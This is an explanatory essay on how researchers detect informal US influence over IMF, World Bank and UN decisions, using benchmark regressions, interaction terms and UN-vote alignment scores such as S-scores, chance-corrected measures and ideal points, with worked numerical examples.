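# Measuring informal great-power influence inside international organizations

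## What informal influence is and how statistics can reveal it

International organizations are bodies that governments set up by treaty to do jointly what they cannot easily do alone, such as lending to a country in a financial crisis or authorizing a peacekeeping force. The treaty sets who votes, how much each vote weighs and what majority a decision needs. Powerful members often get more from these bodies than the voting rules entitle them to. Informal influence is a member's effect on an organization's decisions beyond what its formal votes and powers give it. For example, an official from a large member can telephone the head of the organization before a proposal is written, and a government can pay for the programs it likes and leave the rest underfunded. The dominant member of an organization is its most powerful state, which in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank is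 the United States.

Telephone calls leave no public record, so researchers look for their traces in what the organizations do. They have built four main kinds of indicator, meaning observable patterns that serve as evidence of influence nobody can see directly: how closely countries vote with a great power, who receives loans and aid, how quickly the organizations make decisions, and whose nationals hold the posts. *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, cites several such studies for the view that the United States has considerable informal influence over the big international lenders and that its allies tend to get better programs than other countries.

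The same concern applies to an AGI consortium, a proposed project in which several governments would own and oversee the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. One member might dominate the project regardless of its charter, and the others would need a way to detect this.

### Four organizations and how they vote

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in economic crisis. It pays out each loan in stages, and before each stage it checks that the borrower has made the policy changes it promised. Economists call these required changes conditionality. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), the IMF has 191 members, and a member's votes depend on its quota, a core financial contribution that broadly follows the size of its economy. An executive board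 of 25 directors, each representing one country or a group of countries, makes day-to-day decisions, including those on loans. The Managing Director, who heads the staff, chairs the board. According to the IMF, the board works largely from papers that management and staff prepare. The United States has the largest share of the votes, at 16.49 percent. Major policy changes need 85 percent, so the United States can block them alone, but approving a single loan needs only 50 percent.

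The World Bank, which finances development in low- and middle-income countries, has a similar design. A board of 25 executive directors decides on loan proposals from the Bank's President, and each country's votes depend on how many shares it holds, according to the World Bank. The Bank has several arms with separate shareholdings. The United States had 16.05 percent of the votes in the main lending arm in April 2026, and 9.56 percent in the arm that serves the poorest countries at the end of 2025, according to the World Bank's *United States* page. By custom, US citizens have also held the presidency of the Bank and the second-highest post at the IMF since the two institutions opened, according to the Congressional Research Service.

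Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the United Nations (UN) General Assembly. Important questions such as the budget need two-thirds of the votes, but members adopt most resolutions without a vote, after informal talks on the text (United Nations, *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*). The Assembly's resolutions are not legally binding (United Nations, *How Decisions are Made at the UN*). A vote there has few consequences for a government but publicly shows its position, so researchers use recorded votes to judge how closely a country is aligned with a great power.

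The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. Under Chapter V of the UN Charter, it has fifteen members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States permanently, and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two years. A decision of substance needs nine votes, including those of the five permanent members, so each of those five has a veto. An elected member's vote is valuable to other governments during its two-year term and much less so afterwards, and researchers have used this rise and fall to study informal influence.

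### How seventeen percent of the votes can be enough

Randall Stone, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, developed a theory of how formal votes and informal control are related. In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008), he asked how a country with about seventeen percent of the votes can have a controlling interest in the IMF.

The American veto at the IMF applies to large changes and operates publicly. In 2023 IMF members agreed to increase quotas, but by December 2025 the increase still could not take effect because the US Congress had not authorized the American part. An individual loan needs only half the votes, but the United States is some 33 points short of that. Under the formal rules, it can neither approve a loan to an ally nor block a loan to a rival on its own.

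Stone explains informal influence by how the board works. The directors' votes are nearly always unanimous, and directors cannot amend a loan program because the staff have already negotiated it with the borrower. Whoever shapes the Managing Director's proposal therefore shapes the result. Formally, that is the Managing Director's privilege, but the United States often intervenes before the proposal exists. According to a summary of a talk by Stone from the scholars' network PONARS Eurasia, governments that oppose an American position mostly abstain once it reaches the board. In the same talk, he argued that a state's influence depends on how actively it takes part, citing Belgium as more influential than China.

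Information matters as much as access. In practice, the IMF keeps the key negotiating papers from its directors, including the brief that limits what a negotiator may concede. The officials Stone interviewed were unanimous on this, and their reason was that a director who knew the staff's limit might pass it to the borrower. The practice also leaves most governments uninformed, but the United States has ways around it. Its director routinely interviewed the heads of IMF missions to Latin America before and after their trips, and senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the talks with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea during the crises of the 1990s. The IMF's location in Washington also helps. Stone compares the United States to a minority shareholder who controls a company by making an effort that the other owners do not. Some of this may be out of date. By 2013, Stone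 reported that the IMF had become far more open with the public about its loan conditions, though the board was as weak as before and members saw no more of how decisions were made.

*Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) explains why other members accept informal influence by distinguishing three kinds of power. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Structural power is having good alternatives outside the organization that would hurt the other members if a state used them. Informal power is the ability to get what one wants inside the organization by going around the normal channels, which has some drawbacks for the state that does it. A state with good alternatives cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that damages it badly, since everyone knows it could act alone. Weaker states have worse alternatives, so their promises are easier to believe.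 The members therefore strike a bargain, which they rarely spell out. Strong states take temporary control when their interests are intense, and in exchange weak states get a larger share of the formal votes than their resources would command.

In an organization subject to informal influence, the staff apply the rules in ordinary business, and the large members don't interfere because they share the organization's aims of sound budgets, open trade and a market economy. But when a friendly government is about to default, the dominant member may want something the rules don't provide for, and then it intervenes. In Argentina in 2001, the State Department and the National Security Council pushed for more IMF lending, while the US Treasury, which monitors the IMF for the US government, was at first reluctant. US foreign policy conflicted with the economic policy that the United States normally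 wants from the Fund.

Each intervention uses up some of the organization's legitimacy, which for Stone means other states' continued voluntary participation. If the dominant member intervenes too often, membership stops being worthwhile for the rest, but if it can never intervene, it may turn elsewhere. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) gives an example of each danger. The IMF leaned so far toward American preferences that it lost much of its standing in the developing world, and the United States sidelined the Security Council when the Council did not back American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq.

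Stone compared his theory with two simpler ones, and the three predict different patterns in the data. Some critics see the IMF as simply an instrument of American power. In that case closeness to Washington should always help a borrower, and it is hard to explain why weak states join at all. Others, drawing on the public choice school, see the IMF as a bureaucracy that its owners don't control and that adds conditions to enlarge its own role. In that case closeness to Washington should hardly matter, and the most desperate borrowers should face the most conditions. If Stone is right, closeness helps in some cases but not in others.

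Scholars also disagree about whether power is what drives informal practices. Abbott and Biersteker (2024), in *Informality in global governance an introduction*, point out that these practices can complement formal rules as well as override them. In the journal issue that Stone introduced in 2013, Mareike Kleine argued that lawmakers in the European Union depart from the written procedure mainly to spare governments that face trouble at home, with state power playing little part. Rule-bending is therefore evidence of a dominant member only if it favors that member's friends.

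### The logic common to all the indicators

Board records cannot settle whether the United States influenced a decision. The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors both lenders, notes in its explainer *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020) that the IMF generally does not publish its board's discussions and that the board keeps voting to a minimum. In *A better World Bank* (The Japan Times, 2024), two of the Bank's directors likewise described it as accustomed to deciding by consensus. A unanimous vote looks the same whether the United States wrote the proposal or paid no attention to it. Stone therefore warns that models of majority voting explain little about organizations whose members rarely vote.

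Researchers look for informal influence in an organization's decisions, using the same three steps whatever the indicator. First, they estimate what the organization would have decided under its own rules, without pressure, as a benchmark. Next, they measure how close each country is to the dominant member. Finally, they test whether closeness helps predict decisions that the benchmark does not.

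For an IMF loan, the benchmark uses facts that an economist with no political interest would consider, such as how far the country's foreign reserves have fallen, how much debt it must soon repay, whether its currency has dropped, and whether its ministries can carry out a program. The written rules don't specify which combinations of these facts justify a loan, so researchers use many past decisions to estimate how the IMF usually treats countries with similar figures.

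If the benchmark comes from ordinary practice, it already includes any influence that shaped that practice. The indicators can therefore detect exceptions, but they cannot detect the influence a member had over the original design. Conditionality is the best example. The IMF's founding articles do not mention it, and Stone recounts that the United States insisted on it over the objections of the rest of the membership. Comparing loans could not reveal this influence, because every borrower since has faced the same regime.

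An alignment score measures how close a country's foreign policy positions are to those of a powerful state. Researchers usually build one from UN votes, for example by using ideal points, which are positions on a scale that they estimate from countries' votes. Some instead use the amount of aid the powerful state gives the country.

### Two hundred loan applications

A hypothetical example shows why the benchmark matters so much. Suppose a lender receives 200 applications in a year, 80 from countries that vote closely with its dominant member and 120 from other countries. It approves 60 of the 80, or 75 percent, and 66 of the 120, or 55 percent. The approval rate for aligned countries is 20 percentage points higher, a gap that a journalist could report as a sign of influence.

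Now suppose the lender's rules favor sound applications, and an outside panel has graded all 200 as strong or weak without knowing who sent them. The table shows the two grades separately.

| Applications | Aligned countries | Other countries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 of 80 (75%) | 66 of 120 (55%) | 20 points |
| Strong | 54 of 60 (90%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | 2 points |
| Weak | 6 of 20 (30%) | 22 of 70 (31%) | −1 point |

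The gap almost disappears when strong and weak applications are compared separately, so these figures show no evidence of favoritism. Strong applications succeed about nine times in ten and weak ones about three times in ten, whoever sends them. Aligned countries did better overall because 60 of their 80 applications were strong, compared with 50 of 120 for the others. They may have sent stronger applications because they are richer or have better finance ministries.

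If the lender approved 12 of the 20 weak applications from aligned countries instead of 6, and nothing else changed, the gap among strong applications would still be 2 points. Among weak ones, aligned countries would succeed 60 percent of the time and others 31 percent, a gap of 29 points. This larger gap appears where the rules would normally lead to a refusal. Luck is an unlikely but possible cause. If the 34 approvals had fallen at random among the 90 weak applications, aligned countries would have received 12 or more of them about one time in fifty.

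The whole difference between the two versions comes from six of the 200 loans. The raw approval rates would not have revealed it, because they show a large gap in both versions, 20 points at first and 27.5 points after the change.

Real researchers often lack a blind outside panel like the one in this story and have to rely on grades from the organization's own staff. If staff mark up an ally's weak application to "strong" before it reaches the board, the favor becomes part of the benchmark and the table doesn't show it.

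### The basic regression

Real applicants differ in dozens of ways, and nobody can draw up a table for each combination. Regression does the same job for many factors at once. It is a method that fits an equation to data by finding the numbers that make the equation's errors as small as possible. (In the usual version, it is the sum of the squared errors that the method minimizes.) The equation behind most of the indicators has this form:

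outcome = *b* × alignment + controls + country effect + year effect + error

Each row of data is usually one country in one year. The outcome is the decision under study. It might be 1 if the organization approved a loan and 0 if it refused, or the size of the loan, or the number of days the country waited.

Alignment is the country's alignment score, and *b* is the number that everyone wants to know. It gives the change in the outcome that goes with one more unit of alignment when the other terms stay the same. If the benchmark accounts for everything, *b* should be close to zero. For the 200 applications, with alignment as 1 or 0 and the panel's grade as the only control, *b* comes out at less than 1 percentage point in the original version and at nearly 12 points after the change. (With a single year and one application per country, the country and year effects drop out.)

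The controls are the measurable parts of the benchmark, such as reserves, debt and income. Each has its own coefficient, a number like *b* that the method estimates from the data. In the example, the coefficient on "strong" serves the same purpose as splitting the rows did in the table.

The country effect is an amount that differs between countries but stays the same every year. It absorbs whatever about a country does not change over the period, such as its location, its colonial past, or a long habit of careful bookkeeping, including things no one has thought to measure. Once the equation includes it, *b* depends only on changes within countries, comparing the years when a country moved toward the dominant member with the years when it moved away. A country that has consistently sided with the United States for thirty years therefore adds nothing to the estimate of *b*, even if it received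 favors in every one of those years.

The year effect is an amount for each year that is the same for every country. IMF lending rises and falls with the world economy. According to the Congressional Research Service, it went from a low of $12 billion in 2008 to nearly $250 billion in 2012. Without a year effect, any drift in alignment over the same years could be mistaken for a cause of the lending.

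The error contains everything that affects the outcome but isn't in the model. It only makes *b* less precise, unless something in it is correlated with alignment, in which case it also biases *b*. Suppose a reforming government takes office, votes more often with the United States, and is also more willing to cut its deficit. That willingness makes its loans easier to get. Unless the controls include willingness to reform, *b* will be too high, and a sound decision on the merits will look like a favor.

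A positive *b* also does not show how the effect came about. The dominant member may have telephoned the staff, or the staff may have acted on what that member would want without being asked, which is known as anticipation. Both are informal influence, but only a call would leave a record, such as an entry in someone's diary.

When the outcome is a yes or no, or a small count, many researchers, including Stone, replace the plain sum with a formula better suited to such data. The logic is the same, but *b* no longer translates directly into percentage points, so they have to calculate the size of the effect separately.

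### Why an average can hide influence

The equation above estimates a single *b* for all countries and years, which is the wrong thing to estimate if Stone's theory is right. In his theory, American influence should appear where the United States pushes for an exception to the rules, and only when a country that matters to it urgently needs the money. Stone reasons that the United States loses legitimacy each time it intervenes, and that the borrower has limited goodwill in Washington, which it would be foolish to use up on a loan it could do without.

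Suppose 10 of 100 applications from aligned countries meet all these conditions. If intervention raises the chance of approval by 40 percentage points for those 10 and does nothing for the other 90, the average effect is 4 points. If a researcher compares the 100 with 100 applications from other countries, and approval rates are around one half, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points. A 4-point gap would not be statistically significant, so the researcher would miss the large effect on the 10 applications.

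The altered lender shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Its *b* of nearly 12 points describes no one's experience: it is a blend of 2 points for strong applications, which hardly need help, and 29 points for weak ones, which do. The remedy is to let the effect of alignment differ from case to case, by adding a second term:

outcome = *b*₁ × alignment + *b*₂ × (alignment × weak application) + controls + country effect + year effect + error

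Here *b*₁ is the advantage of alignment for a strong application, 2 points, and *b*₂ is the extra advantage when the application is weak, about 27 points. Statisticians call the added term an interaction. In studies of the IMF, the second factor is more often the borrower's need than the quality of its application. Effects can also run in opposite directions and cancel out. In Stone's study of IMF conditions, US aid was associated with fewer conditions for vulnerable borrowers and more conditions for those under little strain.

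Stone argues that a conditional pattern, such as American friends getting better treatment only in a crisis, is better evidence of influence than an average. Wealth or competent ministries might explain why these countries do well in general, but it is harder to see why wealth would help them only in a crisis. The argument is strong, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. For example, the IMF's economists may ease terms for a large, well-connected country only in a crisis because they worry that the crisis will spread to its neighbors.

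Testing many interactions can produce false positives. A researcher who splits the data by region, income, decade and type of loan will eventually find a group in which alignment seems to matter. If there is no influence in any of twenty groups, on average one will still show an effect that is significant at the 5 percent level. The researcher therefore has to choose the conditions from theory before looking at the results.

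## Measuring how closely a country is aligned with a powerful member

Every regression in the previous section requires a measure of alignment, and a poor measure can create a false sign of influence or hide a real one. UN General Assembly votes are the usual source because each year nearly all governments vote on the same set of resolutions, so researchers can compare countries as different as Chad and Canada.

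The older measure uses military alliances, scoring two countries as similar if they have alliances with the same partners. But states sign alliances for many reasons, as the blog post *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) points out, and most pairs of states have no alliance at all. When Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance*, applied the usual formula to alliances, Britain implausibly scored as closer to China than to the United States throughout the Cold War. Britain and China had both stayed out of alliances with most of the world, and the formula counted each shared absence as agreement.

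### Shares of votes in common and the S-score

The simplest alignment score is the share of resolutions on which a country voted the same way as the United States. If the two countries matched on 7 of 10 resolutions, the score is 70 percent.

This ignores the difference between abstaining and voting no. A country that abstains when the United States votes no has kept some distance, but less than a country that votes yes. The S-score, which the political scientists Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter proposed in 1999, gives abstentions half weight. Researchers code a no as 1, an abstention as 2 and a yes as 3, and then calculate:

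S = 1 − 2 × (sum of the differences between the two countries' votes) ÷ (largest sum possible)

Suppose the two countries vote identically on 7 of 10 resolutions, differ on 2 because one abstains while the other votes no, and cast opposite votes on the last. The differences add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The largest possible sum is 2 for each resolution, or 20, so S is 1 − 2 × 4/20 = 0.6. S ranges from 1, for identical records, to −1, for opposite votes on everything.

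Apart from how it treats abstentions, S contains the same information as the agreement share. When nobody abstains, an agreement share of 80 percent always corresponds to an S of 0.6, and a share of 50 percent to an S of 0. Replacing one with the other in a regression then changes the units of *b* but not its statistical significance.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

On the S scale, zero is supposed to mean that two countries are neither similar nor opposed. Two countries that voted independently of each other would average zero if each voted yes half the time, no half the time, and never abstained. But most resolutions that come to a vote pass comfortably, so most countries vote yes most of the time, and two such countries will often agree even if they have little in common.

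Häge proposes comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement that two countries with these habits would show by chance:

corrected score = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

His numerical example uses alliances, but it works equally well for votes. Two countries each vote no on 2 of 10 resolutions, never the same ones, and yes on the rest. They disagree on 4 of the 10, which gives an S of 0.2, a mildly friendly score. If each voted no at random one time in five, they would disagree 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 percent of the time. The corrected score is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.32 = −0.25, which is mildly hostile. The negative score makes sense because two countries that each vote no twice cannot disagree on more than 4 resolutions.

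The two common versions of the correction are Scott's pi, which pools the two countries' voting habits, and Cohen's kappa, which uses each country's own. The choice matters when one country votes no much more often than the other. If one votes no on 70 percent of resolutions and the other on 30 percent, and they disagree on 40 percent, pi is 0.20 and kappa is 0.31. Kappa is higher because it treats a general tendency to vote no as irrelevant to the relationship. Ignoring general tendencies is reasonable for alliances, since a small country may have few of them simply because it has little to offer. But voting no is as easy as voting yes, so a government's frequent no votes probably reflect its actual views. Häge therefore considers pi the better choice for UN votes. The dataset *Chance-Corrected Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity (FPSIM Version 2) Data* provides ready-made scores of all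 three types for 1946 to 2015.

### Resolutions that never come to a vote

These scores usually leave out the many resolutions that the Assembly adopts without a vote. In most years from 1945 to 2011, the Assembly held recorded votes on between 10 and 50 percent of its resolutions (Häge and Hug 2016, *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*).

An example with invented data shows how leaving out resolutions adopted without a vote can distort measured disagreement. In each of two years, the United States and the Soviet Union disagree on 4 of 10 resolutions, or 40 percent. All the other countries join them in supporting 2 of the resolutions in the first year and 4 in the second, so those pass without a vote and are missing from the voting records. Measured disagreement is therefore 50 percent (4 of 8) in the first year and 67 percent (4 of 6) in the second,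 although neither government changed its position.

Häge and Hug count consensus decisions as yes votes by every member present. A government may join a consensus reluctantly or under pressure, but Häge and Hug argue that the same is true of a recorded yes vote. Counting consensus decisions matters most for comparisons over time. Within a single year, it adds the same resolutions to every country's record, which raises all the agreement shares without changing their order, apart from small differences due to absences.

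The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusion. Häge and Hug repeated a well-known 2000 study by Alberto Alesina and David Dollar, which had found that countries voting with a donor at the UN received more of its aid. When Häge and Hug included consensus decisions and corrected for chance, the link was no longer robust.

### Votes that the State Department lists as important

Many General Assembly resolutions concern issues that matter little to the United States. Since the 1980s, US law has required the State Department to report on how UN members vote, and the report identifies the votes that the department considers important. Some researchers calculate agreement only on those votes.

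Measuring agreement only on votes the State Department considers important has the advantage that the United States itself has chosen the issues. A country that sides with it on ten of these votes is probably more useful to it than one that agrees on fifty routine ones. But a short list makes the score noisy. According to Häge and Hug, the department chose only 10 recorded votes per session in the 1980s, so one vote changed a country's agreement share by 10 percentage points. The list also depends on what American officials want to emphasize that year. Since 1988 it has included consensus decisions, which in many years have outnumbered the recorded votes. American diplomats are also more likely to lobby on the issues they consider important, so agreement on them may partly reflect pressure.

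### When the agenda changes

General Assembly votes depend on the Assembly's agenda, which changes from year to year. Suppose a country disagrees with the United States only about nuclear disarmament. The country votes yes on every resolution, while the United States votes no on disarmament and yes on everything else. In the first year 2 of 10 resolutions concern disarmament, and in the second year a new crisis raises the number to 6. The two countries' rate of agreement falls from 80 to 40 percent, although neither has changed its position.

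| Score | Disarmament is 2 of 10 votes | Disarmament is 6 of 10 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement share | 80% | 40% |
| S-score | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Scott's pi | −0.11 | −0.43 |

The agreement share falls by half and the S-score goes from positive to negative, although neither government has changed its views. S changes by 0.80, while pi, which corrects for chance agreement, changes by 0.32. The correction would not have reduced the change if the two countries had split their agreed votes equally between yes and no.

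Adding a year effect to the regression doesn't solve this either, because a new agenda affects countries differently. Suppose another country disagrees with the United States only about debt relief, and debt relief shrinks from 6 of the 10 resolutions to 2. Its agreement share rises from 40 to 80 percent while the first country's falls from 80 to 40. The average of the two is 60 percent in both years, so the year effect removes none of the change. If the second country happened to receive an IMF loan the following year, the loan would look like a reward for a policy change that never took place.

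### Ideal points, step by step

Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, developed the score that most researchers now use. They estimated each country's position on a single line from 1946 to 2012, and they interpret that position as the country's attitude to the US-led liberal order. The method treats countries like students taking a standardized test and resolutions like the questions. Examiners can estimate a student's ability from the questions answered correctly, provided they also estimate how hard each question was.

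Each country has a position on the line in each year, its ideal point. Each resolution has a slope, which measures how sharply it divides countries along the line, and two thresholds. A country's support for a resolution is:

support = slope × ideal point + random error

The country votes yes if its support is above the upper threshold, no if below the lower one, and abstains if in between. The error term covers everything else that affects a vote, such as a favor to a neighbor.

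For example, suppose a resolution has a slope of 1 and thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, and the error follows a standard bell curve. A country at position 1 then has a 69 percent chance of voting yes, a 24 percent chance of abstaining and a 7 percent chance of voting no. For a country at −1, the chances of yes and no are reversed. If the slope were only 0.1, the country at 1 would vote yes 34 percent of the time and the country at −1 would do so 27 percent of the time, so we could learn little about their positions from their votes. If the slope is negative, countries at the lower end of the line are more likely to vote yes.

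Researchers observe only the votes, so they must estimate the positions, slopes and thresholds together. They can start with a rough guess of countries' positions, use it to estimate each resolution's slope and thresholds, use those to improve the positions, and repeat until the estimates barely change. The final estimates are the values that make the observed votes most likely.

So far, the positions from different years can't be compared. If every country moved up the line by 1 and every resolution's thresholds rose by its slope, the predicted votes would be the same. A researcher who saw more countries voting no could not tell whether governments had changed their minds or diplomats had written harsher resolutions.

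Researchers can compare countries' positions across years because the Assembly votes on some subjects repeatedly in almost identical words. Bailey and colleagues identify these repeated resolutions by their content and require each to have the same slope and thresholds every time. Suppose twenty resolutions like the one above appear in two successive years, and a country votes yes on 14 of them in the first year and 6 in the second. Because the thresholds are fixed, the country's position must have changed, from about 1 to about 0. Once the repeated resolutions have fixed the countries' positions, researchers can place new resolutions on the same scale by looking at who supports them.

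This solves most of the problem in the disarmament example. Each of the four extra disarmament resolutions gets its own slope and threshold, and the country votes on them as its old position would predict, so its ideal point should stay roughly where it was. But a single line can't fully describe a country that sides with the United States on everything except one topic. If that topic fills most of the agenda, the country's estimated position may still drift toward the opposing side. Bailey and colleagues say only that their scores are less sensitive to changes in the agenda than earlier ones.

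Researchers turn ideal points into an alignment score by taking the distance between a country's position and that of the United States. A larger distance means less alignment, so favoritism toward friends appears as a negative *b* for loans and a positive *b* for conditions. The distance also changes when the United States moves, for example after a change of president. Since the United States is usually near one end of the line, this changes almost every country's distance by the same amount, and a year effect removes the shift.

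### Doubts about the ideal-point model

Using repeated resolutions requires two strong assumptions, that the same wording divides countries in the same way each time and that the main line of disagreement stays the same for decades. The same text about a war may mean something different after a ceasefire. Häge and Hug point to two studies of the US Congress that tested similar methods and found that the necessary assumptions almost never held. Häge and Hug prefer chance-corrected scores, which don't require the researcher to decide how many dimensions foreign policy has. But those scores reduced the swing in the disarmament example by only about half, and in some cases they would not reduce it at all.

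In *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, Bailey and Voeten (2018) looked for a second dimension. They found a stable one from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s, when rich and poor countries were in conflict. The Non-Aligned Movement, whose members stayed out of both Cold War blocs, and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, strongly influenced the agenda in those years. Before and after that period, the second dimension is sometimes important but neither stable nor easy to interpret. They conclude that one dimension is enough for most purposes, and that researchers studying one issue, such as human rights or arms control, may do better with estimates made for that issue.

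Many studies of IMF lending begin in the 1970s or early 1980s, when a poor country might side with Washington against Moscow but oppose Washington on economic questions. A single alignment score combines the two, so researchers can't tell which one the IMF rewarded.

Gallop and Minhas, in *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, criticize S-scores and ideal points for discounting patterns that involve more than two countries. For instance, two governments that never vote identically may still belong to the same circle of partners.

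### A test with different measures

If the United States favors its friends at the IMF, the effect should not depend on how researchers measure friendship. Copelovitch and Powers (2021) tested this in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?*, using four measures of a country's distance from the United States. They presented the paper at a conference and do not appear to have published it in a journal.

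The first measure was the usual one, the distance between ideal points from UN votes. The second treated joining a treaty like a yes vote, so a country is close to the United States if it has joined the treaties the United States joined and stayed out of the others. The third did the same with membership of international organizations with worldwide reach. The fourth used only intrusive organizations, which can settle disputes or enforce decisions, such as the World Trade Organization, the development banks and the IMF itself.

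For each measure, Copelovitch and Powers also calculated the distance from the average position of the G5 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom), long the IMF's largest shareholders. They then used distance in one year to predict whether a country started an IMF program the next year, how large the program was, and how many conditions it had, giving some kinds of conditions more weight. The data on program starts cover up to 159 countries from 1974 to 2014. The equations include country effects and controls such as population, national income, type of government and past IMF programs.

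The table shows the change that goes with being one standard deviation further from the United States, a typical difference in distance. If the United States favors its friends, the first two columns of figures should be negative and the last positive. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level, and a dagger marks those significant only at the 10 percent level.

| Measure | Distance from | Chance of a new program | Program size | Weighted conditions |
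|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN votes | US | −3.4 points† | −1% | +9.8* |
| UN votes | G5 | −4.5 points* | −3% | +5.4 |
| Treaties | US | +5.7 points* | +62%* | +10.4* |
| Treaties | G5 | −0.4 points | +11% | +11.8* |
| Organizations | US | +2.3 points | −11% | −3.1 |
| Organizations | G5 | +0.7 points | −35%† | −9.6 |
| Intrusive organizations | US | −1.3 points | −5% | +25.8* |
| Intrusive organizations | G5 | −0.9 points | −12% | +25.6* |

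With UN votes, the result for new programs is in the direction earlier research suggests. Countries started programs in about 13 percent of the years in the data, so a fall of 3.4 percentage points is about a quarter of the usual chance. With treaties, countries further from the United States were more likely to get a program and got larger ones, which is the opposite of what earlier research suggests. The measures based on organizations show no clear relationship with program starts or size. Only the results for conditions fit the usual view fairly well, since countries further from the United States tended to get more conditions on three of the four measures.

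Copelovitch and Powers conclude that the evidence for American dominance inside the IMF is mixed at best, and they emphasize that distance from the G5 predicts new programs better than distance from the United States does. The G5 version fits somewhat better, but the difference between the two estimates (4.5 and 3.4 points) is smaller than the standard error of either (1.8). For conditions, the US version fits slightly better. American and G5 influence are hard to separate because the G5 countries vote so much alike. In earlier work, Copelovitch found that their voting similarity scores with borrowers were correlated with one another at between 0.75 and 0.94. Some scholars argue from this that the G5 run the IMF jointly, and a regression that includes only the US score can't rule that out.

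The treaty result does not necessarily show a lack of American influence, because the United States has stayed out of some major treaties that its closest allies joined. The other four G5 countries all belong to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example. A country that ratifies it therefore moves away from the United States on this measure by doing what Germany and Japan did. The treaty measure may also capture something entirely different from the UN measure, since the correlation between them is only about 0.19. Yonatan Lupu, the political scientist who created the treaty measure, found that trade was the best predictor of which treaties countries join.

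Three features of the study also limit what its weak results can show. The controls leave out foreign reserves and debt payments, which are among the main reasons for an IMF loan, so the benchmark is incomplete. The equation has no year effects, so when a change in the American position alters almost every country's distance in the same year, a surge in IMF lending around that time could look like its result. It also estimates an average effect, which can hide the conditional influence that Stone's theory predicts.

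Copelovitch and Powers tested whether friends of the United States do well at the IMF even when it stands apart from the rest of the G5, as they should if it dominates the organization. They found no such effect in most versions of the test. The exception used membership of organizations to predict program size. In that version, when the United States was further from a borrower than its G5 partners were, greater distance from the United States went with a smaller program. They interpret this as a hint that the United States can shrink programs for countries it dislikes, but not as a general result, because it depends on the measure. They did not test whether the borrower's need made a difference, so their results do not rule out Stone's claim.

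### Are votes a sign of friendship at all?

One of Copelovitch and Powers's two deeper objections to using UN votes is that a government can vote with the United States without giving up anything. They compare the General Assembly to the reception after a summit, where the conversation is informative but settles nothing. They consider ratifying a treaty or joining an organization better evidence of real ties, because those acts impose lasting obligations.

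The other objection is that ideal points measure how far a government shares American views, not how important the country is to the United States. They do not measure whether it hosts a military base, owes money to American banks or borders a rival. Egypt and Pakistan mattered a great deal to Washington, but their voting records do not explain the terms of their IMF loans. Erik Voeten, who helped develop the ideal-point scores, makes the related point that two states that vote together agree about the fate of a resolution, which is different from having close relations.

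The fact behind the first objection, that votes have no consequences for the governments casting them, is also an argument for using them. A government has little reason to misrepresent its views in such a vote, so Stone and others have used votes as sincere signals. Commitments such as defense pacts also depend on what a country is able to do. Häge points out that Luxembourg and Bolivia have no defense pact because neither could help the other in a war, so the lack of a pact isn't evidence of whether their governments agree. Votes are also available for nearly every country and year.

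Both sides are partly right because they are asking different questions. UN votes suit a researcher who wants to know whether the IMF favors governments that share American views. A researcher who wants to know whether it favors countries that the United States needs should measure that need directly, for example with aid, troops or bank loans. Stone expects the United States to intervene when its interests are urgent, so UN votes alone are a poor test of his theory.

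The link between alignment and IMF lending could also be weak because the United States helps its friends outside the IMF. During the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve gave the central banks of Brazil, Mexico and Singapore swap lines, which let them borrow dollars in exchange for their own currency. Copelovitch and Powers argue that such help almost certainly made an IMF loan unnecessary for most of the countries that received it. In a regression, these countries would appear as friends that received nothing from the IMF, even though the United States had helped them.

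Borrowers have to apply, so an ally that never asks for a loan can't receive a favorable one. In 1995 the US Congress would not support a $40 billion rescue of Mexico, and the Clinton administration could find only $20 billion of its own. The IMF then approved a larger loan than the European members wanted. Copelovitch and Powers think the other members agreed because the United States had shown that it could not do more by itself, while the standard view treats the loan as a clear case of American influence.

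### When aid buys the votes

The argument so far has assumed that alignment leads to favors, but causation can also run the other way. Copelovitch and Powers cite work by David Carter and Stone, who found that some states vote with the United States because it can credibly threaten to cut their aid. In *Understanding state preferences with text as data*, Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017) also list aid and loyalty to voting blocs among the pressures on governments when they vote.

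Suppose a country usually votes with the United States 40 percent of the time. American officials promise to support its next IMF loan if it cooperates, its agreement share rises to 60 percent, and the loan arrives the following year. The data would look the same if the country had moved toward the United States out of conviction and been rewarded with the loan. Researchers often use the previous year's alignment score, as Copelovitch and Powers do, so that a loan can't affect the votes used to explain it, but a loan promised before the vote still can.

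The direction of causation matters less for detecting informal influence in this case, because the United States has still used the IMF for its own purposes. The problem is worse if the United States pays for votes with its own aid. That money may improve the country's finances and make it a better candidate for a loan on the merits. The country then votes with the United States more often and gets more IMF loans, even if no American official contacted the IMF.

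Vote buying also makes the expected sign of *b* unclear. The United States has no reason to pay a country that would vote with it anyway, so the best targets are governments that would otherwise vote the other way. The link between alignment and loans is positive if a powerful member rewards its friends, but it can be negative if the member buys votes from its opponents. If it does both, the two effects may cancel out and leave *b* close to zero.

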